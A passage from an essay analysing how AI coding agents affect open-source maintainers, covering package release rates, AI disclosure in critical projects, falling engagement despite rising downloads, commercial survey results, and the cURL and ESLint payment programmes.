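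The model also compares the total number of packages in two settled states, whereas Staltz counted monthly additions. τ includes maintenance after release, and developers who published packages in April 2026 had done very little of that by the time Staltz wrote about them in May. A better test would be to count how many of those packages still receive fixes in 2027 or 2028.

Release rates were rising before modern coding assistants existed, which is another reason to be careful about crediting AI. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found that packages created in 2014 had 6 releases in their first year, those created in 2019 had 10, and those created after ChatGPT's release had about 13. Tools that automate testing and publishing could explain this trend as well as AI does. Staltz's jump was much more sudden and came when coding agents had improved greatly, so AI is a more convincing explanation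 for it.

### Less change in established projects

AI seems to have had less effect on established open-source projects than on the creation of new packages. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) compared activity in open-source projects before and after they adopted coding agents and found no reliable jump in the number of code changes. Demirer and colleagues found a 180% increase, but they followed developers across all their work, including projects they had just started. Both results could hold if developers put much of their extra output into new projects.

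Declared AI use in important packages also remains low. Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk examined 15 large projects in the first half of 2026 and found that fewer than 1% of code changes credited AI. Nesbitt, in *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages*, looked for more kinds of credit in a much larger set of projects and found a rate of 4.13% over the same six months.

These are minimum figures, because many contributors don't disclose their use of AI. They also cover only accepted changes, so a project can have little AI-written code even if its maintainer spends hours reviewing many AI-written pull requests and rejects most of them. According to Zorz, authors writing for the ACM, a society of computing professionals, warn that coding tools add to this review work while many projects lack reliable funding.

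On the other hand, agents seem to help maintainers keep up with problems. Before adopting agents, projects in *From Conversation to Contribution* closed about 40 issues for every 100 opened. Afterwards, they closed about 96. Issues also fell from 29.6% to 19.2% of all issues and pull requests that people opened. Maintainers may have been having fewer conversations about problems and receiving more finished code, though the change could have other causes.

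### Use without contact

The economists' mechanism requires people to use open-source packages while having less contact with their maintainers. Two findings fit this. Koren and colleagues show that downloads of Tailwind rose while Stack Overflow questions about it declined. Staltz found the same pattern for date pickers, the small calendars on web forms. Google searches for React date pickers fell by about 80% between 2024 and 2026, but downloads of the package react-datepicker kept growing, and grew faster in 2026.

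A drop in searches for a package is consistent with a loss of engagement, because people who stop searching for it are less likely to reach its documentation. But neither comparison measures what maintainers earn, and programmers may simply have moved their questions from Google and Stack Overflow to private chats.

The most direct evidence comes from experiments with six coding models, which *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party* attributes to Koren's group. In these experiments, often-recommended packages gained downloads but not engagement. The January paper does not contain the experiments, and the abstract of Koren and colleagues' CEPR version does not mention them. The results are relevant to the vibe discount, which the paper assumes to be 1 in its main case and does not estimate. If extra users bring no extra engagement, that assumption is roughly correct.

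Models tend to recommend packages that are already popular, so some of the growth in those packages' downloads might have happened without any recommendation. A convincing test would have to compare recommended packages with similar ones that models don't recommend.

Even a clean result would not show whether maintainers had lost anything. The model has a fixed number of users, so every new AI-mediated user is one fewer direct user. In reality, some AI-mediated users are people who could not have built software before. Suppose a package has 1,000 direct users, each worth $1 to its maintainer. If 300 of them switch to agents, and agents also bring in 2,000 people who would never have used the package otherwise, AI-mediated users make up 77% of the total, but the maintainer loses only $300, or 30%.

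In this example, downloads grow without engagement, as in the reported experiments, but the maintainer loses much less than you would expect from the share of users who rely on AI. The number of remaining direct users matters more than the agents' share. For Tailwind, that number fell, since visits to its documentation dropped by about 40%. Comparable figures for many different packages would do more to settle the argument than more download counts.

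### What open-source companies report

Companies that sell products or services based on open source are more optimistic than the Tailwind story suggests. The main source is the Linux Foundation's *The State of Commercial Open Source 2026* (2026). In November, the foundation announced that 72% of commercial open-source companies reported a net positive effect from AI. The companies also ranked brand and trust, not code, as their top competitive advantage.

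This result counts against the idea that AI ruins every business built around open-source code. But a company can benefit from AI because its own programmers work faster, even if fewer customers discover its products. A survey of companies also leaves out those that have already closed and the volunteers who never formed a company.

Commercial open source depends heavily on large customers. Koren and colleagues cite an estimate that large enterprises accounted for more than 69% of the market for open-source services in 2022. A supplier can send a salesperson to a bank rather than rely on the bank's programmers to notice an advertisement in the documentation. Koren and colleagues also expect such businesses to suffer less. The survey is therefore encouraging for companies that already have a trusted name, but weak evidence about unpaid maintainers and new projects.

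Bleasel agrees that trust was always more valuable than the code. He sees OpenAI's deal for Astral, which makes tools for Python programmers, as a way to acquire people, like Anthropic's purchase of Bun. But a buyer needs to know who the right people are, and developers of small packages may find it harder to prove their skill if nobody discusses their work.

### Paying for reports and code

Even if the diagnosis is right, some ways of paying can make a maintainer's work harder. When Daniel Stenberg ended cURL's rewards for reporting security flaws in January 2026, only about one report in 20 was valid. Geerling's article also includes a complaint that reporters would make "extreme efforts" to defend a finding but would not write a fix or help improve cURL in the long term. Geerling himself thinks they used AI to chase "quick cash bounties".

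AI would attract such reporters because it can make reports profitable even when few succeed. Suppose a project pays $500 for a valid report, and one in 20 succeeds. Each report earns $25 on average, which is far too little for a day's work but attractive if an agent can write one for $1. Meanwhile, the project has to read 20 reports to find one real flaw. If each takes an hour and a maintainer's time is worth $100 an hour, the reading costs $2,000 on top of the $500 reward.

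A refundable deposit could change this. If reporters had to put down $30 and lost it when a report was invalid, those with a 5% success rate would lose money on average. A careful researcher who was right half the time would still earn about $235 per report. The deposit would discourage some honest beginners, and somebody would have to settle disputes over which reports were valid.

In 2022 ESLint began setting aside $1,000 a month for outsiders who made useful contributions, including code, documentation and answers to other users' questions. It later changed the amount to 10% of its monthly income. Payments rose from $7,900 in 2022 to $24,680 in 2025 and totalled $51,180 over the four years. ESLint ended the programme on 13 November 2026 for reasons other than cost.

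Nicholas Zakas, who created ESLint, says the project wanted to reward people for taking the time to learn how the software worked. When AI-generated pull requests began arriving in 2025, it accepted them but decided not to pay for them. It then asked contributors to disclose their use of AI. Only some did, and better models made it harder for the team to tell which contributions were AI-generated.

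Other people then began accusing contributors of secretly using AI. They commented on pull requests, searched the monthly payment reports for suspects and sent Zakas private warnings. He writes that this "took the joy out of the contributor pool", and that the team was tired of investigating who had written what.

Paying for all useful code, whether a person or an AI wrote it, would have ended the investigations. But it would have encouraged people to send far more AI-generated code, and ESLint would no longer have been paying for what it valued. A finished pull request used to be fairly good evidence that somebody had learned about the project, but now they may only have given an agent a task.

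The programme had also helped ESLint find new maintainers. Most first-time contributors had not heard of it, but the payments encouraged people to come back, and some later joined the team. Zakas does not yet know whether people who contribute using AI will become as committed. ESLint's decision reduces the current team's workload but may make their replacements harder to find.

cURL and ESLint paid for individual submissions from almost anyone, and AI made submissions easy to produce but not to check. Revenue sharing and sponsorship mainly pay the people responsible for software that others already use, so neither case is a direct argument against them.

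A fund that paid a fixed amount for every new package would have the same problem. At the rate Staltz observed in spring 2026, paying $100 per new npm package would cost $10 million a month, even before the offer encouraged anyone to publish more. A fund could wait a year and pay only for packages that still had users and an active maintainer. That would avoid much of the waste, but developers would have to get through the first year without the money.
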